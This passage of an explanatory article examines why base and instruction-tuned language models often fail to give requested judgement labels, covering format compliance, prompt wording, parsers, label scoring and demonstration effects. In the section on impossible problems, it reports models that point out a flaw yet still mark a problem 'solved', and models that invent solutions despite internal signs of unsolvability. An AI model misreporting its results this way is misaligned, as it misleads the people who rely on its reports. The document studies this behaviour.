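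The same method worked on an instruction in the prompt. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data and retrained the model, its accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. The retrained model scored 15% with "Think step by step".

These experiments show that a phrase can work as an instruction because of the texts in which it appeared during training. If the same holds for judgements, we would predict that "Answer Correct or Incorrect" draws a label from a base model only if labels often followed similar phrases in its training data. The effect of a phrase can also come from several stages of training. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, possibly because the model had learned the association earlier.

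Accuracy was 69% to 71% when Wang and colleagues inserted the cue "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of a response, but only 23% to 30% when they inserted it between the third and sixth paragraphs. With no insertion, the model reached 38%.

The formula suggests that an opening might matter so much because each token the model writes also affects which kind of document is likely. Suppose the response begins with "6" in 70% of exercises with solutions, 5% of exam sheets and 1% of grading records. Once the model has written "6", the probability of a grading record falls from 10% to about 0.2%. The model will then probably finish the solution, and it may never produce a label even if it writes for longer.

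If this explanation is right, changing the apparent source of the prompt should make the model more likely to give a label, even without demonstrations. A researcher could test this by putting the rolls problem under the heading of a teacher's marking record, with columns for the student's work and the mark, while keeping the request for a label the same. If the model then gave a label more often, that would support the explanation.

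### Many wordings of one judgement

The splitting of probability between synonyms, which Holtzman and colleagues called surface form competition, affects free generation as well as label scoring. Suppose a base model gives these probabilities for the first token after the rolls prompt (again invented):

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 0.12 |
| "Wrong" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
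| "The", opening "The student made a mistake" | 0.10 |
| "False" | 0.08 |
| "6", opening a fresh calculation | 0.30 |
| all other tokens together | 0.20 |

The model assigns a total probability of 0.50 to judging the student's work and 0.30 to solving the problem. But greedy decoding chooses "6" and produces a solution, because no single wording of the judgement is more probable than "6". Sampling would produce a judgement about half the time, but a program that looks for only the two permitted labels would find one in about 12% of outputs.

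Reading many sampled outputs would show whether the probability is split among different wordings of a judgement. If it is, differently worded judgements should be common in the samples, whereas they should remain rare if the model is continuing a solved exercise. Synonyms cannot explain Guo and colleagues' example, where nearly all the probability was on an answer to the quoted question rather than on another wording of the requested forecast.

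### Training on mathematics

The maths-tuned models tested in *MR-GSM8K* were trained on data that was often similar to GSM8K, the source of the test's original questions. *MR-GSM8K* concludes that this narrow training overfitted the models to one format, a question followed by its solution. Adding demonstrations to the prompt seemed to make the problem worse for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, possibly because they included several more maths questions.

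Not all maths-tuned models failed in this way. With three demonstrations, MAmmoTH-70B labelled 89.8% of the right solutions correct but only 2.8% of the wrong ones incorrect. In another test, *ProcessBench* (2024), models had to find the earliest error in a solution. On GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 100% on right solutions and 15.5% on flawed ones. It must have returned readable verdicts to score 100%, so its main weakness was accepting wrong solutions. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 96.9% on right solutions and 49.8% on flawed ones.

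None of these results isolates the effect of mathematics, because the models also differ in size, starting point and tuning method. The results concern fine-tuning, and maths-heavy pretraining could affect a base model differently. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Qwen2.5-Math base models attempted every maths question when given only the question. This is consistent with a strong tendency to solve problems, but the models were not asked for a judgement.

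A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model further, one of them on much more mathematics, and give both the rolls prompt. It should also test both copies on a task without mathematics, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative. If the copy trained on more mathematics did worse only on the maths judgements, the habit of solving would be a likely cause. If it did worse on both tasks, the extra training might have weakened instruction following in general.

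### Solving as a step in judging

A person marking the rolls problem might first work out that 6 × 14 is 84. A model may do the same, so its worked solution may be the start of an unfinished judgement. Researchers could check this by adding "The student's solution is therefore" after the model's own solution. If the model then usually gives the right label, it had already done the working needed for the judgement and only failed to state the result.

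Judging prompts differ on whether the model should solve the problem first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) shows that the prompt for Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark for chat models, requires the judge to write its own answer before judging any others. In *RefCritic* (2025), a prompt for criticising a student's solution includes the instruction "Do not solve the problem yourself".

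*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 models, instruction-tuned by default, as verifiers of other models' solutions. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Case studies showed that they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. The researchers then used another model to check the verifiers' reasoning for mistakes on a larger scale. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution had a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a correct solution.

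At least 39.1% of these rejections therefore included an attempt to solve the problem. The share could be higher, because the figure excludes cases where the verifier solved the problem correctly but still rejected the solution. It also covers only wrong rejections, so it does not measure how often verifiers solve problems across all their judgements.

Verifiers do more than compare final answers. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B check wrong solutions to mathematics problems that every model in the study sometimes got wrong. It rejected 68% of those written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it had only solved each problem and compared answers, it should have mattered much less which model wrote the solution. The researchers found that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and suggested that this makes their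 wrong solutions more convincing.

Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee a right judgement either. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the better of two responses to a question, and separately to answer the question themselves. Depending on the model, they chose the worse response on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so a model would reach the highest rate if it guessed on about 70% of these problems and judged the rest correctly.

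When the prompt included the right answer, all the models' judging accuracy rose to about 95%. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models solve problems less well while judging than when they only solve them. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before its verdict, with half the reward for each. Its average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. They report that the gap between solving and judging fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict.

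Models also tend to estimate their chance of being correct more accurately after solving a problem than before. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, let them answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The second estimate was usually more accurate, and the improvement was largest in mathematics.

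The self-improvement study *Mind the Gap* reports similar evidence from base models. Some medium-sized models, including Llama-3 8B, gained nothing when the rating came directly from the probability of "Correct", but always gained when they wrote a justification before the score. A model that needs to write out its working may judge badly when it has to give a label immediately, even if it follows the format perfectly.

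Simple facts are different, because a model may recognise a right answer before it can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to accept the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the cure. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to recognise it. The need to solve a problem before judging an answer is therefore a better explanation for solutions to maths problems than for unwanted answers to factual questions.

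A model may be unable to check solutions even when checking is easier in principle than solving. A filled-in sudoku grid takes little work to check, but *Mind the Gap* found that only the largest base models gained from rating their own solutions to 4-by-4 puzzles. Selecting highly rated solutions added 17 percentage points to Qwen-2 72B's 8.8% accuracy but nothing to Qwen-2 7B's 2.1%.

In other cases, the prompt limits the judgement. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models had enough mathematical ability to judge proofs, but standard prompts did not reliably draw it out. A set of prompts aimed at specific errors improved their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by up to 9.1%. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

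### The familiar task after instruction tuning

An instruction-tuned model can still do the usual task instead of the requested one. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on requests that conflicted with familiar tasks. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, name the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a maths problem.

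To separate disobedience from lack of ability, the researchers counted only the items that a model got right under the normal instruction. Their failure rate is

P(right answer under the unusual instruction | right answer under the normal instruction)

When asked for a wrong answer to these items on RACE-Middle, a reading test for school students, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) gave the right answer 95.72% of the time. The largest (27 billion) did so 4.15% of the time. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 79.75% to 0.53% and from 70.63% to 1.38% between the smallest and largest models. Choosing letters at random would give the right answer about 25% of the time, so the smallest model gave it far more often than chance and the largest far less often.

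The multiple-choice tests used label scoring, which made a worked solution impossible, so their results show a pull towards the usual answer, not the usual format. On the maths problems, the models wrote text freely. Larger models were generally more likely to follow the request to double the answer, but MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, was an exception. The 27B model solved 97.04% of these problems under the normal instruction, yet its rate of failing to double the answer was higher than the 9B model's.

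Extra instructions may also fail to change a judgement that a model has already made. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* found that when models labelled toxic text, adding information to the prompt corrected only 36.4% of their zero-shot errors. Errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct.

A model has good reason not to solve a maths problem that is incomplete. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either a necessary fact or the question itself from existing problems. One problem originally gave a bicycle's speed in feet per minute and asked for it in inches per second. The altered versions left out either the speed or the request to convert it.

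Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, asked for the missing information only about 25% of the time when the prompt contained just an incomplete problem. The rate rose to about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if they needed to. Without that instruction, DeepSeek-R1 asked for clarification on only 4.27% of the problems based on MATH-500 that had their question removed. When a problem was missing a fact and DeepSeek-R1 did not ask for it, its reasoning was about twice as long as on complete problems.

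A model may invent a solution even when its internal activations indicate that the problem is unsolvable. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 1,102 unsolvable maths problems. They trained two kinds of probe, small classifiers that take these activations as input. One predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the other predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its response. Responses that invented a solution differed from those that declined to solve the problem mainly on the second probe.

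Warnings in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable also had more effect on the second probe. For Gemma-4-31B, a mild warning changed the second probe's prediction alone in 34.6% of cases and the solvability probe's alone in 6.6%. This suggests that the warning mostly affected what the model was going to write. However, the solvability probes were less accurate for every model, so they could have missed real changes.

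The best recent models can reliably reject impossible problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems that contradicted themselves or described an impossible state, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that problems might be flawed. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected 7. Ability to solve did not fully account for the differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible ones.

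Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model correctly pointed out the flaw in its text, but then solved a corrected version of the problem and wrongly gave the status "solved". In a later test of four models, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of flaw and a reason. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

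## Following the answer format and being right are two measurements

Most evaluations count an output as wrong if the model writes a solution when the prompt asked for a label. A low score can therefore come from the model rarely giving labels, from its labels often being wrong, or from both.

Suppose a model receives N items, R of its outputs contain one readable allowed label, and C of those labels are right. Then

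format compliance: v = R / N

conditional accuracy: a = C / R

overall accuracy: C / N = v × a

### Splitting an accuracy gap

Here is an invented example in which a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart each judge the same 1,000 student solutions:

| Model | Readable labels | Right labels | v | a | v × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 300 | 195 | 30% | 65% | 19.5% |
| Instruction-tuned | 980 | 686 | 98% | 70% | 68.6% |

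The overall gap is 49.1 percentage points, although the conditional accuracies differ by only 5. If the base model had its counterpart's compliance but kept its own conditional accuracy, it would score 0.98 × 0.65 = 63.7%. Compliance therefore accounts for 63.7 − 19.5 = 44.2 points of the gap, and conditional accuracy for the other 4.9.

The share of the gap attributed to each change depends on which is made first. Raising conditional accuracy first takes the base model from 19.5% to 0.30 × 0.70 = 21.0%, and raising compliance then adds the remaining 47.6 points. In this example, compliance explains at least 90% of the gap in either order.

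A more serious weakness is that the items a model labels are not a random sample. The calculation assumes that the base model would also be right 65% of the time on the 680 extra items. But it may have labelled mainly the solutions with obvious mistakes and started solving the harder problems itself. If it were right on only half of the extra items, it would reach 195 + 340 = 535 right labels, or 53.5%, and compliance would account for 34.0 points. Based on the counts alone, the result could be anywhere from 19.5% to 87.5%.

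Comparing the two models only on the items that both labelled removes one difference between the samples, but it gives no information about the items that the base model left unlabelled.

When a study reports only overall accuracy, that figure can also put an upper limit on compliance. If half the solutions are correct, random labels are right 50% of the time. A base model whose labels are at least that accurate, but whose overall accuracy is 19.5%, can have labelled at most 0.195 / 0.50 = 39% of the items.

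### Five pairs of models with a three-token limit

An early study, *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), reported how well several base models and their tuned counterparts followed the answer format. The models were asked to answer 742 difficult science questions with A for yes, B for no or C for "I do not know". C was the right answer to the 232 questions about open scientific problems. The prompt contained a short instruction and four demonstrations. Open-weight models could write only three tokens, and a program searched those tokens for A, B or C.

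These are the shares of outputs without a readable answer, in per cent. Meta's chat and instruct models had also had preference training:

| Model | Base, greedy | Tuned, greedy | Base, sampled | Tuned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 15.2 | 55.8 | 27.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 23.9 | 9.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.6 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 4.6 |
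| Llama-3-70B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 2.9 |

Two of the base models followed the answer format almost perfectly under greedy decoding, so a base model can give readable answers. Both did much worse with sampling, which sometimes picks a less likely first token. Some tuned models also failed often. Under greedy decoding, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave no readable answer to 69.3% of the questions, while version 0.2 failed on 8.9%.

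The table's figure for Llama-2-7B needs caution because the study reports an overall accuracy of 2.1% for the model, which is impossible if none of its outputs was readable.

Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy was 12.0%, against 44.4% for its instruct version. Dividing by compliance, the share of answers that followed the format, gives conditional accuracies of 0.120 / 0.247 = 48.6% for the base model and 0.444 / 0.999 = 44.4% for the instruct version. If the base model had followed the format as often as the instruct version and kept its own conditional accuracy, it would have scored 48.5%, so the difference in compliance accounts for more than the whole gap.

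We can't safely conclude that the base model judged better, because the comparison depends on which questions it labelled. It got none of the open problems right, so all its right answers, about 89, were to the 510 questions with known answers. If it labelled both kinds of question equally often, it was right on about 70% of the known-answer questions it labelled. If it labelled only known-answer questions, it was right on 49% of those it labelled. The instruct version was right on 64.5% of all 510.

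### Label mass under four prompts

Compliance also has a counterpart in label scoring: the label mass, or total probability of the permitted labels. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured it for models from 2024 and 2025 on 25,316 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and mathematics. They tried four prompts, each with three demonstrations. The average label masses, in per cent, were:

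| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long instruction, headings and bold type | 23.7 | 99.1 | 70.0 |
| No instruction, plain text | 59.3 | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| Long instruction, plain text | 41.4 | 95.6 | 44.8 |
| Long instruction, answer inside tags | 16.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 |

The instruction-tuned models led the base models by 75 points under the first prompt but trailed them by 23 under the second, which ended with "The correct answer is". A study that used only one of these prompts could find a large advantage for either group. The prompts differ in several ways, so the results do not show which feature mattered most, but they fit the view that a base model does best when the label is the natural next word of an ordinary text.

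Even when label mass was low, at least one permitted letter was usually among the likely continuations. Müller and colleagues also counted the questions for which no permitted letter was among the 20 most probable tokens. With the first prompt, five of the six base models had at most two such questions. The count could change sharply with the prompt. Mistral-Nemo-Base had none with the first prompt but 12,574, about half of the questions, with the third. Instruction-tuned models had such questions too. With the plain-text prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had 6,270, while its base model had one.

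The sixth base model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had no permitted letter among the top 20 on any question with any prompt. The instruction-tuned version had one on every question with the first prompt. The researchers attributed the base model's result to poor understanding of the task. But it failed on every question even with three demonstrations in each prompt, which could also have a technical cause, such as wrongly prepared input. The result is therefore weak evidence about base models in general.

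The researchers then used structured decoding, which restricts the model's output to A, B, C or D, and Gemma's count of unreadable answers fell from 25,316 to zero. They warned that a forced answer can have the right form but no connection to the question, and they left the Gemma base model out of their analysis of label probabilities. They also left all base models out of a second experiment that needed long answers. Exclusions like these can make the base models that remain in published comparisons look more compliant than base models as a whole.

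### The same options under different labels

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested whether it matters if a question labels its options A, 1 or I, which should make little difference to a model that follows formats reliably. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. The instruction asked for the label alone, and an answer counted as right only if the output matched the right label exactly. All decoding was greedy.

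To fit the models on one graphics card, the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits. They tested the largest models on only 5% of the questions. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Option labels | MMLU accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro compliance | MMLU-Pro compliance, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 42.2 | 22.3 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Numbers | 63.1 | 35.5 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
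| Roman numerals | 32.6 | 20.2 | 44.1 | 56.1 |

With numbers, every model scored above random guessing on both tests. With Roman numerals, ten models scored below random guessing on MMLU and nine did on MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.6% on MMLU with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals. It could clearly answer many of the questions, so its score with Roman numerals is a poor measure of that ability.

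These figures also show that conditional accuracy can be misleading. With lettered options, Qwen2.5-3B gave a readable label on 7.1% of MMLU-Pro questions and was right on 3.9%, so its conditional accuracy was about 56%. With numbered options, it gave a label almost every time and was right on 31.6%. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with about 56% for letters and 39% for numbers. The models probably gave a letter more often on questions that were easy for them, and using letters is unlikely to have made them better at the questions.

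Three further experiments changed the prompt:

- Without the instruction, average accuracy fell under every label style, by 1.9 to 10.8 points. The fall was largest for Roman numerals, and only the fall for letters on MMLU was not statistically significant.
- Without the text of the options, the models had to choose between bare labels. Average accuracy on MMLU was 23.3% with numbers, 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals.
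- With three examples in the prompt, average accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 3.1 points for letters and 3.3 for Roman numerals, and fell by 0.2 for numbers. None of these changes was statistically significant.

The second experiment gives a rough measure of compliance. A model that cannot see the options should be right on about 25% of the items it labels, so if it labels a share v of all items, its overall accuracy should be about v × 0.25. Dividing the measured accuracy by 0.25 gives an average compliance of 93% for numbers, 56% for letters and 52% for Roman numerals. Unusable outputs are therefore enough to explain the scores below chance.

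In the third experiment, examples had no significant average effect on compliance, but they had large effects in opposite directions on some models. With three examples, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance for letters rose from 15.0% to 79.1%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 97.0% to 80.1%. Compliance averaged over the three label styles rose for 12 of the 20 models.

Lim and Lim claim that the preference for numbers comes from the base models and that instruction tuning fails to remove it. They compared five base models with their tuned versions and reported the differences in accuracy. Subtracting these from the tuned models' scores gives the accuracy of the base models. For three of the pairs, zero-shot accuracy on MMLU-Pro was, in per cent:

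| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 4.6 | 20.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 4.6 | 25.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.8 | 31.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 8.4 | 39.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 38.6 | 47.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 52.5 | 48.8 | 44.8 |

All five base models did best with numbers, which supports the first half of the claim. The second half holds only for some models. Tuning reduced the difference between Qwen2.5-14B's best and worst label styles from 33 points to 8, but increased Llama-3.1-8B's from 30 to 37. Across all five pairs, each tested with and without examples, the difference shrank in five of ten comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, Lim and Lim leave open how much of the variation between model families comes from pretraining and how much from instruction tuning.

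The comparison does not report how often the base models followed the answer format, but their accuracy again puts an upper limit on it. Guessing on MMLU-Pro is right about 10% of the time. If Llama-3.1-8B's readable answers were at least that accurate, the base model gave a readable letter on at most about 38% of the questions.

### Removing the chat template

Giving a base model and its tuned counterpart the same plain text, without a chat template, removes one difference between them but may make the tuned model follow the requested answer format less often.

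*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* shows how large this effect can be. The researchers gave six security threats to eight instruction-tuned models, limited each output to 100 tokens and checked every output by hand. With greedy decoding and no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave a usable answer for all six threats with its template and for three without it. Across 60 sampled outputs with examples in the prompt, the cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct had an invalid-output rate of 0% with its template and 41.7% without it.

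The template did not always help. In the same sampled condition with examples, 70.0% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's outputs were invalid with the template and 16.7% without it. The template made little or no difference to validity for most of the 8-billion-parameter models.

The study also combined quality and compliance as in the formula above, multiplying the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added categories, by the share of valid outputs. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing the template lowered the F1 score on valid outputs from 45.5% to 40.0%, but the combined score fell to 20.0%.

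A 1-billion-parameter model had the highest F1 score under greedy decoding, 75.0%, but it gave usable answers for only two of the six threats, and its combined score was 25.0%. With only six threats, each greedy output changes the invalid rate by 16.7 points, so these figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it usually is.

### Prompts designed for base models

Model developers need to test base models during pretraining, long before there is a tuned version to test. In *BOSE* (2025), Luan, Tian and colleagues looked for prompts that make such tests more reliable. One prompt called the model an expert and told it to reason and put its answer in a box. The other had only the headings "Problem" and "Solution". They tried each with and without worked examples, on five maths tests and one logic test. The average accuracies of four of the base models, in per cent, were:

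| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and examples | Headings | Headings and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

These tasks show how much a score can depend on the prompt. With the instruction alone, Llama-3.1-70B scored far below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With headings and examples, the difference between the two models was about 6 points. The tasks asked for solutions, so they do not measure how often a base model gives a judgement.

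A low score could mean that the program missed right answers in unusual formats. To check this, Luan and colleagues had a language model read the outputs and judge the answers. On questions from Chinese university entrance exams, the score rose from 1.0% to 4.9% under the instruction prompt and from 23.4% to 24.4% under the prompt with headings and examples. On a set of college maths questions, the scores rose from 2.9% to 9.9% and from 18.9% to 24.4%, respectively. The program had missed some right answers, but most of the difference between the prompts remained because the tested model reached fewer right answers under the instruction prompt.

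The prompt also affected which base models seemed best. The researchers ranked six Llama base models and their six tuned counterparts, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

On a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, the rankings agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs formed by the six models when the base models had the instruction prompt, and on 14 when they had headings and examples. The average correlation over the six tests rose from 0.412 to 0.778. For the researchers' own smaller models, it rose only from 0.073 to 0.261, so even with the better prompt, the base models' scores were a poor guide to which of them would be best after tuning.

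Luan and colleagues removed the list of options from multiple-choice questions and scored each answer's text as a continuation of the question. A 1-billion-parameter model's scores rose more steadily during pretraining with this method than with scoring the option letters. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between score and amount of training was 0.382 with letters and 0.778 with answer text. Using this correlation to compare the methods assumes that the model's ability grew throughout training. It also favours a method that doesn't require the model to match an answer to its letter, which Falcon-7B's results on ARC suggested can be a separate difficulty.

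Some developers give each kind of model a different prompt. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, gave base models five demonstrations. They gave instruction-tuned models only the question and extracted the answer with a pattern-matching rule. They also chose tasks with fixed sets of answers, because base models often failed to follow instructions in open-ended tasks. Separate prompts give each kind of model a reasonable chance to perform well, but a difference in scores between the two groups then reflects both the training and the prompt.

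### Output limits, parsers and label scoring

A short output limit can hurt either kind of model. With a limit of three tokens, "The student's solution is incorrect" is cut off before the label. Instruction-tuned models that answer in full sentences therefore comply less often, which narrows the gap between them and base models. A base model that starts with a calculation also fails, though it might have given a label with more room. But a short limit helps a base model that writes the right label and then invents another exercise, because the labels in that exercise never reach the program.

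Reasoning models need much higher token limits. Müller and colleagues first allowed 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gave no readable answer to 6,242 of the 25,316 questions under the first prompt. After they raised the limit to 10,240 tokens and added structured decoding, the number fell to 58. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Changing the parser, the rule that extracts the label, can change the gap even if the outputs stay the same. Suppose 400 of the tuned model's 980 labels in the invented example were inside full sentences. A parser that requires an exact match would reject them. If the remaining 580 were still right 70% of the time, overall accuracy would fall from 68.6% to 40.6%, and the gap would fall from 49.1 points to 21.1.

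A loose parser can narrow the gap by crediting the base model with labels it only copied. If it found 200 such labels and half happened to be right, the base model's overall accuracy would rise from 19.5% to 29.5%, while its conditional accuracy would fall from 65% to 59%.

Lim and Lim's results show how a parser can affect measured compliance. When the prompt asked for letters or Roman numerals, many models wrote numbers instead. Accepting these answers raised the count of models with average compliance above 80% from 7 to 13 without examples, and from 6 to 15 with them. The models had still disobeyed the instruction, but a program might be able to recover their choice if the number gave the position of an option.

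Label scoring and structured decoding set v to 100% for every model, so any remaining gap comes from which labels the models choose. In the invented example, the base model might be right on 600 items under label scoring and the tuned model on 700, a gap of 10 points compared with 49.1 in free generation. The 10-point gap is more useful for judging whether the models can tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the 49.1-point gap for deciding whether a program can use their written answers. If a researcher scored the base model's labels but read the tuned model's text, the gap would be 68.6 − 60.0 = 8.6 points, because only the tuned model would lose marks for unreadable answers.

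## What examples in the prompt add for a base model

Demonstrations had mixed effects in the studies above. They more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's maths scores in Luan and colleagues' tests, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse with four demonstrations than with the question alone. To find out what demonstrations contribute, researchers have changed one part of them at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

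### Four things a demonstration can supply

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguished four things that a model could take from a demonstration, and designed a test for each:

| What it supplies | In the rolls prompt | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The set of labels | Correct and Incorrect | Use random English words as labels |
| The layout of an answer | A problem and solution, then one label | Leave out all the labels or all the inputs |
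| The kind of input to expect | Word problems with students' solutions | Use random sentences from other texts as inputs |
| The rule linking inputs to labels | Solutions with mistakes are Incorrect | Assign the labels at random |

The experiments used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Five of the six models were base models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3. The sixth, MetaICL, had further training on prompts made of demonstrations.

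The researchers scored each model in two ways. The direct method is ordinary label scoring, based on P(y | x) for a label y and an input x. The channel method picks the label with the highest P(x | y). For the rolls problem, it would compare the probability of the problem and solution after "Correct" with their probability after "Incorrect".

Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The other changes usually lowered scores more. Random sentences as inputs lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four model and method combinations tested. With the direct method, random English words as labels led to scores 5 to 16 points below those with random labels from the right set. With the channel method, which doesn't have to predict the label, the difference was at most 2 points.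 Demonstrations without input-label pairs were about as useful as no demonstrations, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly took the rule from pretraining and used the demonstrations for the other three things. However, with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much there. There were also exceptions to the average results, such as a financial sentiment dataset on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

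All these tests used label scoring, so they do not show whether the demonstrations made a model more likely to write a label. Layout could matter more in free generation.

### Frequent, recent and common labels

Demonstrations can also bias a model towards particular labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three such biases in GPT-3:

- It favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt. This also affected questions of fact. With four demonstrations, the 2.7-billion-parameter version repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although this was right only 24.7% of the time.
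- It favoured recent labels. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that are common in general text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases help explain why the order of demonstrations matters. Reordering one set of four film reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another prompt, swapping the only two demonstrations lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

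Zhao and colleagues corrected for the biases by giving the model an input with nothing to judge, such as "N/A". The last demonstration in the few-shot rolls prompt has the label Incorrect, so the model might favour that label. With invented numbers, the correction works as follows:

1. Keep both demonstrations, but replace the rolls problem and the student's solution with "N/A".
2. Read the probabilities of the two labels and rescale them to sum to one. Suppose this gives 0.7 for Incorrect and 0.3 for Correct. An unbiased prompt would give 0.5 for each.
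3. Put the rolls problem and solution back and read the rescaled probabilities again. Suppose they are 0.8 for Incorrect and 0.2 for Correct.
4. Divide each probability by its value for "N/A", and choose the label with the higher result.

The formula for the last step is

corrected score(label) = P(label | item) / P(label | "N/A")

For the rolls problem, this gives 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 for Incorrect and 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 for Correct, so the judgement stays the same. Suppose another student solves the problem correctly, and the model gives 0.6 for Incorrect and 0.4 for Correct. The corrected scores are 0.86 and 1.33, so the judgement changes from Incorrect to Correct. With two labels, the correction just moves the threshold. Here, the judgement is Incorrect only if the model gives that label more than 0.7, instead of 0.5.

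Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs. The correction often improved accuracy a lot. With eight demonstrations, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest GPT-3 model already scored 95.6% on this task and fell slightly, to 95.3%.

The researchers also tried 15 prompt layouts for the film reviews, including questions with answers, conversations and text resembling a web page. Some layouts had higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy depended heavily on the choice of examples in all of them. The correction raised the average and worst results across the layouts and reduced the differences between them.

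For classification, the correction compares only the permitted labels, so it does not change the label mass. A base model that was about to write a solution to the rolls problem would still write one. For tasks with written answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected the probabilities of all possible first tokens, but none of these tasks asked for a judgement.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

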